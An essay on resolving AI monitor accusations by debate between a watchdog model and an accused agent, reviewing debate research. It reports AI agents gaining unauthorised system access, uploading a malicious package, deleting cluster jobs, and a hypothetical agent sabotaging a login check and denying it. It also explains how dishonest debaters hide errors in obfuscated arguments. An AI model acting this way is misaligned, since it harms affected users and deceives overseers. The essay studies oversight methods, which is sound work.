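# Resolving disputed accusations through debate between accuser and accused AI

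## The accuser, the accused and the judge

Companies that build AI systems now use other AI systems to monitor them. The monitored systems are mostly agents, language models that can run commands, edit files and send messages with little human supervision. A second model, the watchdog, reads what the agent did and raises an alarm if something looks dangerous. The agent is then the accused, and a person, the judge, decides whether the alarm is right. (Many experiments use a weaker model as the judge, because human judges are slow and expensive.) The judge could not have found the problem alone, and often cannot tell by looking whether the watchdog has found one. One proposed remedy is to have the accused and the watchdog debate the accusation in front of the judge.

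AI watchdogs are used mainly because AI models produce more material than people can check. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company looked for other such incidents in about 481 million transcripts, the step-by-step logs of what a model wrote and did. A crude first search for things like web addresses narrowed these to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At five minutes each, a human reader would have needed nearly four hundred years of full-time work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company document of that name, says that in routine monitoring, human reviewers see about 50 agent runs a week after automated filters discard the rest. OpenAI, whose agents attacked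 the AI-hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026, is also expanding the monitoring of its internal agents, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

Sending more of the alarms to people helps less than one might hope. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns. A human had to rule on each flag, but faults arrived faster than the company could filter or fix them, and some reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use. Those flags concerned training tasks rather than an agent's conduct, but people reviewing conduct face much the same problem, because they also have a queue of alarms that each take a lot of work to verify.

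A judge who hears only the watchdog, and has no time to redo its work, has to trust its verdict. The watchdog may accuse an innocent model or clear a guilty one. *Hodoscope* (2026), a paper on detecting misbehaviour in agents, includes typical watchdog instructions, which tell the monitor to go by what the code does and not take the agent's claims at face value. This is sensible, but it gives a true explanation little more weight than a false one. Monitors can also trust the accused too much. When Anthropic tried new monitors on its past incidents, they missed the most serious one because the accused model's written reasoning persuaded them that the environment was a simulation and no real harm was occurring. So hearing the accused does not automatically improve the judgment. The case for debate is that an opponent is there to contradict what the accused says.

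### A weakened login check

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to rebuild the part of its software that handles customer accounts. The agent submits a change of 60,000 lines across several hundred files. Nobody at the company will read all of it, but a watchdog does, and it reports that the agent deliberately weakened the login check so that it sometimes accepts expired one-time passcodes, which the old code always refused. The agent replies that it moved the expiry test to another file, where the test runs earlier, and that nobody can log in now who could not before. The judge is an engineering manager who reads code well enough but has never worked on this system, and she has an hour to decide who is right.

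The watchdog's one sentence contains three claims:

- **Act:** the agent removed the expiry test from the login function.
- **Effect:** people with expired passcodes can now get in.
- **Purpose:** the agent made the change in order to weaken the check, and not by mistake or while tidying up.

Some of these can be true while others are false. If the agent is right about the other file, the act happened but the effect did not. If the agent forgot a case, both happened, but the accusation of sabotage is still false.

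Once the watchdog has given the manager a file and a line, she can check the act herself by comparing the old version with the new one, which takes minutes. She needed the watchdog to find the place, but she does not have to trust its account of what is there.

She can partly check the effect. If the watchdog names the circumstances, she can set up a test account, let a passcode expire and try to log in. If she gets in, the agent is wrong on this point. A failed login is much weaker evidence that the agent is right, because the flaw may appear only under conditions she did not try, and the agent claims that no route through the 60,000 lines of code lets anybody in.

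She has no test at all for purpose, and even developers with far better tools struggle to establish it. In the worst of the incidents that Anthropic assessed, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The company had no doubt that this happened, but had trouble establishing why. In July it said, based on the models' reasoning, that they appeared to have attacked real targets because they took them for part of a simulation. By September it had re-run the model from points inside the transcript with altered evidence and examined its internal activations, and had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. Even then, the evidence from the model's internals only weakly suggested a gap between its statements and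 its internal state. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* recounts a smaller case, in which an agent deleted a large number of jobs on a computing cluster. The company thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because no monitoring record of the run exists.

The accusation should include purpose, though leaving it out would be convenient, because the right response depends on it. A careless mistake requires repairing only one function, whereas deliberate sabotage puts everything else the agent has written in doubt. The manager should rule on act, effect and purpose separately, because act and effect are enough for her to block the change today, while purpose is still undecided.

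### Debate and consultancy

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game in which two AI agents receive a question, state their answers and then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human then decides which agent said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent recommends Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The human has to judge only the point at which the agents stop having answers, not everything that bears on the choice. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated this as an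 empirical question, and also offered a formal theory of what debate could achieve with an idealised judge.

An accusation differs from that game in two ways. First, the 2018 proposal was chiefly a way of training AI systems, which could answer without debating once training was over. The debate in the login dispute is a hearing about one past event, and the parties bring to it whatever habits their training gave them. Second, the agents in the original game could choose what to argue, and could even give the same answer, so neither had to defend a falsehood. The coding agent is also free to confess, but if it weakened the check on purpose, it may have a reason to deny doing so that comes from outside the debate and its scoring rules.

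To test whether an opponent helps, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert assigned to argue for one of two answers, the correct one half the time. With human experts and questions about short stories the judges had not read, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, there was no difference, which may reflect the models of 2023 more than debate itself. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested consultancy on questions about scientific and technological discoveries. Accuracy was essentially unchanged after judges heard one expert, going from 51.25% to 48.75%.

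An unanswered accusation is a lot like consultancy, but these numbers are an imperfect measure of what is lost by leaving the accused out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), summarizing the earlier experiments, notes that judges did worse under consultancy when the consultant was given the wrong answer half the time. A decent watchdog accuses mostly when something is wrong, so a judge who simply believes it will do better than one who believes such a consultant. Debate's lead over this form of consultancy therefore probably overstates what a rebuttal adds to the reports of a mostly honest watchdog. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers a fairer comparison for accusations because it uses a consultancy in which no one has to argue for a falsehood.

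A judge can also hear both sides without hearing them reply to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates the two with a "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither speaker responds to the other. Anything debate achieves beyond double consultancy comes from refutation. For the engineering manager, this is the difference between reading the coding agent's prepared statement and seeing it answer a question about line 212.

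### What would make the accusation checkable

We call an accusation checkable if the judge, in the time available, reaches the right verdict more often after hearing the accused's answer than from the accusation alone. This must hold even when either party may be lying.

The judge's accuracy after a debate should be compared with that of a judge who has heard the watchdog before the debate, rather than one who guesses. If the watchdog is right 90% of the time and the judge is right 80% of the time after the debate, the debate has made the judgment worse, even though 80% might look good in an experiment that started from even odds.

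The condition about time matters because a judge with enough time could check everything. The manager, for instance, could spend three months reading the code. Michael and colleagues built a time penalty into their judges' scores. A judge earned log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability she finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times she chose to continue. Under that rule, one more round improves the score if it raises *p* by more than about 3.5% of its current value, say from 80% to 83%. The size of the penalty is arbitrary, but without one the debaters could go on revealing excerpts until the judge had read the whole story, and the experiment would no longer test whether debate can substitute for expertise.

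Debate needs to work even when the watchdog or the accused lies. If it works only when the watchdog is honest, it adds little to believing the watchdog, and if it works only when the accused is honest, we could just ask the accused what it did. The hard cases are a false accusation that the watchdog argues convincingly and a true accusation that the accused denies convincingly.

The judge may wrongly uphold a false accusation, in which case the company throws away good work and perhaps withdraws a sound agent. Or she may wrongly dismiss a true one, and the weakened login check goes live. A single accuracy figure can hide which error she is making. If 90 of every 100 accusations are true, a judge who upholds all of them is 90% accurate but protects no innocent agents. The manager may also be unable to decide. Irving and colleagues regarded an honest admission of ignorance as a fine outcome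 and a successful lie as potentially disastrous. The manager can say that she does not know, but she still has to accept the change or hold it back.

Rebuttal makes accusations checkable in this sense only if neither side can hide the decisive step, the one smaller claim whose truth settles the case, somewhere the judge cannot follow. Irving and colleagues raised this worry themselves, imagining a debate over a proof thousands of pages long and asking whether an agent could slip in a flawed statement that looks logical without the other agent pointing it out. Later researchers called long arguments whose error neither debater can feasibly locate "obfuscated arguments". Either party could try something similar in the login dispute. The agent could explain the missing test by describing how forty files interact, and the watchdog could allege a hole that appears only when those files interact.

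### When the watchdog and the accused are the same model

The watchdog may be a second copy of the accused or a different model, and the choice affects how well it can argue. Debate needs opponents of roughly equal strength, because a much stronger agent may be able to lie in ways its opponent cannot refute. Irving and colleagues achieved this easily by using the same model on both sides. They also suggested letting each side see the other's internal activations, which they thought would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

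One worry about using copies is that a model will be lenient with itself. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that they rated code more leniently in the conversation where they had written it than when the same code appeared in a fresh conversation. On a standard measure of how well ratings separate working code from broken code, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in a single turn. In one setting, the bias made a monitor five times more likely to approve code written under the influence of malicious instructions planted in the files. Merely telling a model that it had written the code did not have this effect. In the login dispute, a watchdog that runs as a separate copy and is shown the change as somebody else's work should therefore avoid most of the bias.

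Shared mistakes are harder to avoid. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model grading another model's answers passes wrong ones when it would have made the same mistake, most of all when both models come from the same provider. A watchdog with the accused's blind spots may therefore accept a bad excuse. Using another company's model reduces the overlap but does not remove it, and this remedy may be weakening. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that different models' errors grow more alike as the models become more capable. Much of the damage from a shared blind spot would also come before any debate begins, because if neither model detects a problem in the new login code, the watchdog files no report and the manager never hears of it.

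## How debate narrows a dispute to one checkable step

Once the accused has denied the watchdog's report, the judge has two incompatible accounts of more material than she can read. Recursive debate narrows the disagreement. One debater breaks its claim into subclaims that would together make the claim true. The opponent picks the subclaim it disputes and does not contest the others. The debater then breaks the disputed subclaim into smaller ones, the opponent picks again, and they continue until the disputed subclaim is one the judge can check.

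In the login dispute, the agent claims that nobody can log in now who could not before. It might offer three subclaims: the expiry test now sits in another file, every login passes through that file, and the test runs before the system opens the account. Suppose the watchdog disputes only the second. The agent then lists the routes a login can take, such as the website, the phone app and the password-reset page, and claims that each one passes through the file. The watchdog disputes the claim about the password-reset page. A round or two later, the manager has to check only whether one line of code calls the expiry test. She does not need to examine the other routes, because the watchdog did not dispute them.

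She can ignore the phone app because of how the agent built its case. Under the classic rule, which Li, Xun and colleagues describe in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a claim is true if all its supporting subclaims are true. The agent's case depends on every subclaim, so the watchdog needs to find only one that is false. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, described this in a podcast interview with Filan (2021) as a search through a tree. One debater has the whole tree of claims in mind, and the other looks for a branch that ends in a flaw. If a capable opponent picks the weakest branch it can find and that branch is sound, the judge has some reason to trust the whole tree.

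This works only if debaters cannot change the subject. In Irving and colleagues' scheme, a debater that switches to a new argument loses. In their example of the enormous proof, one debater says that a certain lemma is the first mistake. If the lemma turns out to be fine, the debater cannot retreat to an earlier one, because it has already said that everything before that lemma was correct.

Without such rules, debates wander. In *Writeup*, a progress report on work at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates between people about tricky physics questions. When the debaters could write freely, the dishonest one dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and kept repeating the most persuasive part of its case. Clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably find the right answer. The researchers therefore introduced a fixed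 format. In each round, a debater made two to four claims in at most 250 characters, and the opponent raised objections, which the debater could concede or challenge. The next round dealt with one challenged objection, and the judge ruled only on the final round.

Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so that anything both sides accepted counted as true. This assumption does little harm if the aim is to find rules under which honesty is the best strategy. It does more harm in a hearing about one event, because if the watchdog and the agent both wrongly believe a subclaim, neither disputes it and the judge accepts it.

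### A million logins in six rounds

Suppose the company has tried the new code on a small share of its customers, and the record of the trial lists 1,000,000 logins. The agent now admits that about 40 of them used expired passcodes, and blames small differences between the servers' clocks. The watchdog says that there were at least 5,000, far too many for the clocks to explain. To rule on one login, the manager has to find out when the system issued the passcode, whether the customer had asked for a newer one and which clock applied. This takes her three minutes, so the whole record would take about 25 years of full-time work. (If a program could do it reliably, she would run the program and need no debate.)

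Suppose also that the agent is right. It cannot refute the watchdog by pointing to a login, because the watchdog has not said which logins it is counting. So the watchdog has to divide the record into ten stretches of 100,000 logins and give a minimum for each. The manager checks that the ten minimums add up to 5,000. If the total is too high, at least one of the minimums must be too high as well, and the agent picks one of those. The watchdog then divides that stretch into ten, and so on:

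| Round | Logins the agent picks | Watchdog's minimum | Agent's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700,001–800,000 | 640 | 5 |
| 2 | 730,001–740,000 | 71 | 1 |
| 3 | 734,001–735,000 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 734,201–734,300 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 734,211–734,220 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 734,218 | 1 | 0 |

After six rounds, the watchdog and the agent disagree about only one login, and the manager spends her three minutes checking it. She has read about sixty short claims, ten in each round, and done a few sums. If the passcode was still valid, the watchdog has failed to support its figure of 5,000. If it had expired, the agent has lost on the point it chose to dispute.

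A record ten times as long would add only one round and ten claims. In general, splitting *N* events into *k* parts each round takes about log*ₖ N* rounds, with *k* claims in each. Splitting the record in half each round instead would cut the manager's reading to about 40 claims, but the debate would take 20 rounds.

An honest watchdog should leave itself some room for error. If it counts 5,000 expired passcodes and claims all 5,000, it can lose the debate over one miscounted login, even though 4,999 would be just as alarming. It would do better to claim at least 3,000, and to set each minimum well below its own count. Claims that fail on one error are also a problem for honest opponents. Li and colleagues point out that if a single wrong subclaim would overturn the conclusion, the challenger may have to check every subclaim to find it. Their new protocol lets the challenger win by showing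 that a claim is this sensitive to a single subclaim.

### What a second debater adds in theory

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to work out how much debate could extend the range of questions a judge can decide. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists usually use polynomial time to approximate what a computer can feasibly do.

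Such a judge can answer some questions unaided. If one agent gives her a solution, she can also settle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as sudoku puzzles. Computer scientists call this class of problems NP. A watchdog that gives the manager a file and a line number helps her in this way.

Many true claims have no short solution that an agent can show the judge. If an agent claims that a certain move wins a game of Go, showing the judge the move doesn't prove the claim, because the opponent has many possible replies. But if two perfect players finish the game from there, even a novice can check that they followed the rules and count the score. If both debaters play perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and most computer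 scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that it also contains much more.

Let *q* be the question and *H* the judge's program, which reads the question and the debaters' statements, then outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| Statements in the debate | The correct answer is yes if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | *H*(*q*) = 1 | P |
| One | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1 | NP |
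| Two | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1 | PSPACE |

The debater arguing for yes chooses the statements marked ∃, and its opponent chooses those marked ∀. If the formula is true, the yes side can win whatever its opponent says, and if it is false, the opponent always has a winning reply, so perfect play produces the correct answer. The proof is short because, by a standard theorem, any problem in PSPACE can be written as such a formula.

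Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about how many prime numbers there are below a very large number. One debater, Alice, states the total and the count for the lower half. Her opponent, Bob, says which half she has got wrong, and they keep halving the disputed range until the judge has to test whether one number is prime. The million-login debate works the same way, with tenths instead of halves. Debaters can also halve a long computation by stating what the computer's memory contained at the midpoint.

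This fails if the process involves chance. A dishonest debater can then choose a plausible outcome for each step, even though the whole sequence is extremely improbable. Similarly, when the dispute is about purpose, an accused agent could offer a separate innocent explanation for each of thirty suspicious edits. The manager might find each explanation believable, and if the debate ends on one edit, she would never see how unlikely it is that all thirty explanations are true.

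The theorem also depends on strong assumptions. The judge must never make a mistake on the final step, both debaters must have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and anything they reveal to the judge must be genuine. For accusations, the last condition depends on whether the records are reliable. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest side may have to simulate an exponential number of steps. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE, but the result does show that a weak judge is not necessarily what limits debate. Disputes about act and effect come closest to meeting the assumptions, because they can end in a line of code or a login. A dispute about purpose may end in a statement about what the agent intended, which the manager still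 cannot check.

### Vague claims and changing stories

The narrowing also fails if a subclaim changes its meaning between rounds. Suppose the watchdog argues that the new code has let in 5,000 people whom the old code would have turned away, because 5,000 logins used expired passcodes and the old code refused every expired passcode. "Expired" could mean that a passcode had passed its time limit or that the customer had since received a newer one, and in this example the old code accepted replaced passcodes until their time ran out. If the agent disputes the count, the watchdog includes the replaced passcodes, which makes the count correct. If the agent disputes what the old code did, the watchdog says that it meant only passcodes past their time limit, which the old code did refuse. The argument is false under either meaning, but the watchdog can defend whichever half the agent attacks.

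Barnes and colleagues saw a dishonest debater exploit ambiguity in a debate about a floating iceberg with an air bubble inside. "The iceberg's displacement" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air, and the debater relied on both meanings. An opponent can ask for clarification when only one word is ambiguous. But when debaters have 250 characters to describe concepts that are new to the judge, there may be more ambiguities than they have room to clear up. The judge cannot simply punish vagueness, because honest debaters are sometimes vague too.

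Researchers proposed letting a debater cross-examine an earlier copy of its opponent. They can restore an AI system to its state when it wrote a claim, before it knew which part would be attacked. The agent could ask this copy of the watchdog whether "expired" includes replaced passcodes. If the copy says yes, the agent disputes what the old code did; if it says no, the agent disputes the count. If several copies disagree, the agent shows the manager the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the manager reads only what the agent chooses to quote.

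In the formal model, cross-examination raises the limit from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. The debater has in effect committed at the start to a story far too long for the judge to read. Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination also helped in their physics debates, but they gave no accuracy figures. They suspected that the game has no equilibrium, which could make training on it unstable.

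Irving and colleagues had already measured the value of commitment in a much simpler game. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a small neural network that acted as judge. One program argued for the correct digit, and the other tried to make the judge choose a wrong one. When the liar had to name its digit in advance, the judge was right 85.2% of the time after four pixels and 88.9% after six. When the liar could adapt as it went along and win with any wrong digit, these figures fell to 59.7% and 74.4%. The effects would probably differ in size for arguments in words, but the liar's ability to adapt gives it the same advantage that the watchdog has with "expired".

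Cross-examination could be especially useful for accusations if the company has kept the agent's transcript. The company could restore the agent to the moment when it submitted the new code, before it knew of any accusation, and ask where the expiry test runs. If the answer conflicts with the agent's later defence, the manager can see this without reading the code, though a defence that matches the answer may still be false.

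### How little the judge has to read

The manager could decide after reading much less than sixty claims. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) introduced a measure called debate query complexity, which is the smallest number of bits a judge must read to be sure of the right answer to a yes-or-no question, whatever the dishonest side does. Bits of the debate and bits of the disputed material both count, but only if the judge reads them.

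To keep this number low, one debater writes out the whole computation in advance. Suppose a circuit, a network of simple logical operations, can compute the answer. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob points to one she got wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that operation and its two inputs. If the circuit has *s* operations, the pointer takes log₂ *s* bits, so the judge reads log₂ *s* + 3 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also call this cross-examination, although it involves no earlier copies.

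In the login dispute, the watchdog would write a ledger with a verdict on each of the million logins and a running total of expired passcodes. The agent would point to one line. The manager would check the verdict on that login and whether the running total follows from the line above. This takes one round instead of six, and the watchdog cannot adjust its count later because the whole ledger is already on file. But the watchdog has to write a million entries, and the agent has to find a false one.

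If an answer depends on every bit of the material, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits, where *n* is the material's length in bits. For a million bits, that is about 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that the questions a judge can settle by reading on the order of log *n* bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slight extension of PSPACE in which the judge also gets some fixed advice for each input length. So in this model, any question that an efficient debate can settle requires very little reading. They say a million-bit input needs about 20 queries regardless of the problem's complexity. That is somewhat optimistic, because their own upper bound for a circuit with a trillion operations is 43, although both numbers are tiny.

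A judge can read even less of the debate by spot-checking it. According to *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995), a judge who chooses at random where to look can settle any problem in PSPACE by reading only a constant number of bits from the debate. That number excludes what she reads of the disputed material. Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted both and found that random choices hardly reduced the total.

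A human judge needs more than these few bits because she has to understand the entry she is checking. The 2026 results also assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would need as little reading.

### Showing that something happened and showing that it did not

A debater who says that something happened can prove it with one example. If the watchdog says the new code accepted an expired passcode somewhere in the record, it can name login 512,077, and the manager can check that login without going through six rounds of debate. The agent can't prove with one example that this never happened, because no single login shows that the other 999,999 were in order. In the notation above, the watchdog is making an ∃ claim and the agent a ∀ claim.

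Debate lets the accused agent respond by challenging the watchdog to name a bad login. If the watchdog names none, how much the manager learns depends on how well it searched. As Barnes told Filan, winning a debate is evidence for an answer only if the opponent is raising all the relevant criticisms. Suppose the manager initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the record contains a bad login. If the watchdog would find an existing one 80% of the time, its failure to find one still leaves a one-in-six chance that there is one. At 99%, the chance drops to about one in a hundred. The company could estimate the watchdog's success rate by planting bad logins in copies of the record and counting how many it finds. Even a perfect search would miss any bad login that is not in the record.

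Either party may have to show that something doesn't exist or didn't happen. The agent can support its claim that the expiry test now runs in another file by pointing to that file. If the watchdog says that the agent never told anybody about moving the test, the agent can refute this by producing a single message in which it did.

For accusations that something happened, this kind of debate is better at protecting innocent agents than at catching guilty ones. A false accusation fails because any login the watchdog names will turn out to be in order. But the manager may also wrongly dismiss a true accusation because the watchdog could not find the bad login. Barnes and colleagues describe a debater that has good reason to believe an example exists but does not know where it is, so it can only choose at random which of its opponent's subclaims to dispute. With one bad login in a million and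 ten subclaims in each of six rounds, its chance of reaching that login is one in a million.

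## How either side can hide the decisive step

A debater that knows its opponent's argument is wrong, but not where, can only guess which subclaim to dispute. A dishonest debater can create this situation on purpose. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported that people in their experiments could often defend a wrong answer with an "obfuscated argument", a long argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate. Every sentence in such an argument can be plain, and nearly every one can be true, so the problem is separate from persuasive wording. Irving and others had already pointed out that the best moves in a debate might be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano then found that people could bring this about while arguing about everyday physics in ordinary language. In 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still described ways of avoiding such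 arguments as an area of active research.

### The physics debates

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. Two people who understood the problem debated it, one arguing for a wrong answer, and a judge who knew little physics had to pick the right answer. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. Judges recruited online were often inattentive, so the researchers began to require a perfect score on a five-question reasoning test. Judges also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debates would still be hard for them.

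The researchers looked for ways the dishonest debater could win, then changed the rules to block them. This work produced the fixed format, cross-examination, and several other rules.

One dishonest tactic was to make only true claims that together gave a false impression. A watchdog might point out that the coding agent read the company's security guidelines, removed the expiry test ten minutes later and left no comment in the code. An innocent agent could have done all of this, and it would then have no false claim to dispute. Barnes and Christiano added a question to every round about which answer that round's claims support, and the opponent could choose to debate that question.

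Another tactic was overconfidence. If a claim is 98% likely to be true, an honest debater says 98%, but a dishonest one can say 99.99% and look better 98 times out of 100. The researchers switched to a scoring rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. With a logarithmic score, for example, the dishonest debater scores 0.02 points more than the honest one when the claim is true and 5.3 points less when it is false, so it does worse on average. This works in training, where debaters argue about thousands of claims. But the engineering manager has only one dispute to settle, and the overconfident side will usually look right.

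Dishonest debaters could also stall by steering the debate back to the same pointless question. Under the new rules, a debater had to give up a little of its score each time it chose what to argue about next. Barnes explained to Filan that a debater who knows where the opponent's mistake is will recover those points when the debate reaches the mistake, while a debater attacking a sound argument never will.

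But the honest debater does not always know where the mistake is. Barnes noticed this while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that without friction it would squirt equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle (a fluid's pressure is lower where it flows faster) to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but could not point to the flaw. The perpetual motion argument might have persuaded a judge, but the judge would then have been weighing one whole argument against another, which recursive debate was meant to make unnecessary.

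### A number with no factors

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two primes. Nobody is known to have found those primes. The judge asks whether the number has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater says it does, because a standard test shows the number is not prime. To show that the test is reliable, the debater offers a two-step proof: a certain lemma is true, and if the lemma is true, the test is always right when it identifies a number as composite.

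The dishonest debater says that there are no such factors. It picks a number X and claims that no prime factor is smaller than X and that none is larger, choosing X so that the two claims seem equally likely. (For this to work, the search has to stop at the square root of RSA-2048, because the larger of the two primes certainly lies above that.)

The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but not which. If it could reliably tell, it could repeatedly narrow the range until it had factored the number. So it can only say that there is a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can make the same claim about the proof, saying that one of the two steps is wrong but that it does not know which.

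If the debaters keep dividing the disputed claims into smaller ones, the honest and dishonest arguments lead to the same kind of standoff. One side says that some small claim is true, and the other says that it is probably true but might be the false one. The judge would have to check a great many claims before she noticed a difference, because every claim in the honest argument is true and almost every claim in the dishonest one is too.

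Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than factoring RSA-2048, so an opponent who finds none has probably lost. They thought the false physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. When they wrote out two honest arguments for comparison, each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. On the final claim the debaters disagreed about most, one put the probability at roughly 100% and the other at 96%, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. A judge cannot reject an argument just because it is long and would fail on a single error, since honest arguments can be like this too.

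### One false claim in a hundred

Suppose the coding agent supports its claim that the new login code is harmless with 100 subclaims, all of which must be true. Each is 99% likely to be true, independently of the others. The chance that all are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the watchdog is right to say that the argument probably contains an error. But if exactly one subclaim is false and the watchdog cannot tell which, it has only a 1% chance of naming the right one. If the manager checks ten subclaims at random herself, she has a 90% chance of missing the false one.

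The judge could accept any argument in which the watchdog fails to identify a false step, but then she would accept this one, which is more likely wrong than right. Or she could reject any long argument when the watchdog says it must contain an error somewhere, but then a dishonest watchdog could defeat a sound defence with one sentence. As with the search for a bad login, finding nothing is weak evidence that nothing is wrong if the search would probably have missed the problem anyway. If the watchdog had only a 1% chance of finding an error and finds none, the argument's chance of being sound is still about 37%.

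In this example, the watchdog should check all 100 subclaims if each takes a model only a minute. Barnes and Christiano agree that with enough computing power to check every step, the debaters could write out their arguments in full and have a model trained to imitate a human look for flaws. This becomes difficult when there are too many steps even for the debaters, or when a single step is hard to settle, such as whether RSA-2048 has a factor in a given range. Cross-examination had raised debate's theoretical limit to NEXP, but Barnes and Christiano lowered it to MA for debaters with realistic computing power. MA is roughly NP with a judge who may also make random choices, so the whole proof has to be short enough for a debater to produce.

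The structure of the argument matters as much as its length. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. If the claim is false but a debater says that 66 of 99 papers support it, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong or misdescribed. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of catching the lie. If the debater says that 50 of the 99 support it, one bad paper is enough to overturn the majority, and the opponent's chance may be only one in 50.

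These odds get worse with every level of subclaims. If each level of a five-level argument resembled the 66-paper case, finding a false step would take on the order of 4⁵ checks, or about a thousand. If each level resembled the 50-paper case, it would take 50⁵, or over 300 million. Li and colleagues proved that no rules can avoid this increase in checks if the debaters can learn how a human would judge claims only by asking about them one at a time. Better rules would have to use some further fact about how people judge claims.

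### What the liar has to know

Barnes and Christiano describe how a dishonest debater can build a misleading argument without knowing where its own error is. The debater takes the answer it has to defend, which may or may not be true, and looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and should support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater argues for the subclaim, then repeats the process. After enough repetitions, either it is defending something true or it has made several false claims that its opponent has let pass.

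They also show how this works in formal logic. The liar has to defend a false statement F. It picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then claims that A is true and that if A is true, F is true. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, but the second counts as true because logicians treat an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. The liar then supports each claim with two more, built in the same way from new statements. One of these four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be that one. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and the liar has not had to find out whether A is true.

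If the debaters are copies that can read each other's activations, the liar is better off not knowing where the error is. If it knew, an honest copy would know too and would go straight to the error. Cross-examination does not help much, because an earlier copy of the liar can answer every question consistently without revealing a location it does not know.

This changes when an argument contains many errors. If a tenth of the subclaims were false, a blind guess would hit one a tenth of the time, and a liar that wanted better odds would have to know where the errors were and steer the debate away from them. Barnes and colleagues showed the difference with a counting problem, and the same reasoning applies to the million logins. In that example, the watchdog claimed at least 5,000 expired passcodes when there were only about 40, and the agent could count every stretch exactly. If the agent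 could count only stretches of 1,000 logins or fewer, it would have to make its first three picks blindly. The watchdog could spread its 4,960 imaginary cases evenly without knowing anything about individual logins, but the stretch of 1,000 that the agent ended up with would still contain about five of them, and the agent would win by counting. If the watchdog had exaggerated by only 50, that stretch would most likely contain no imaginary cases, and the agent would not catch the lie.

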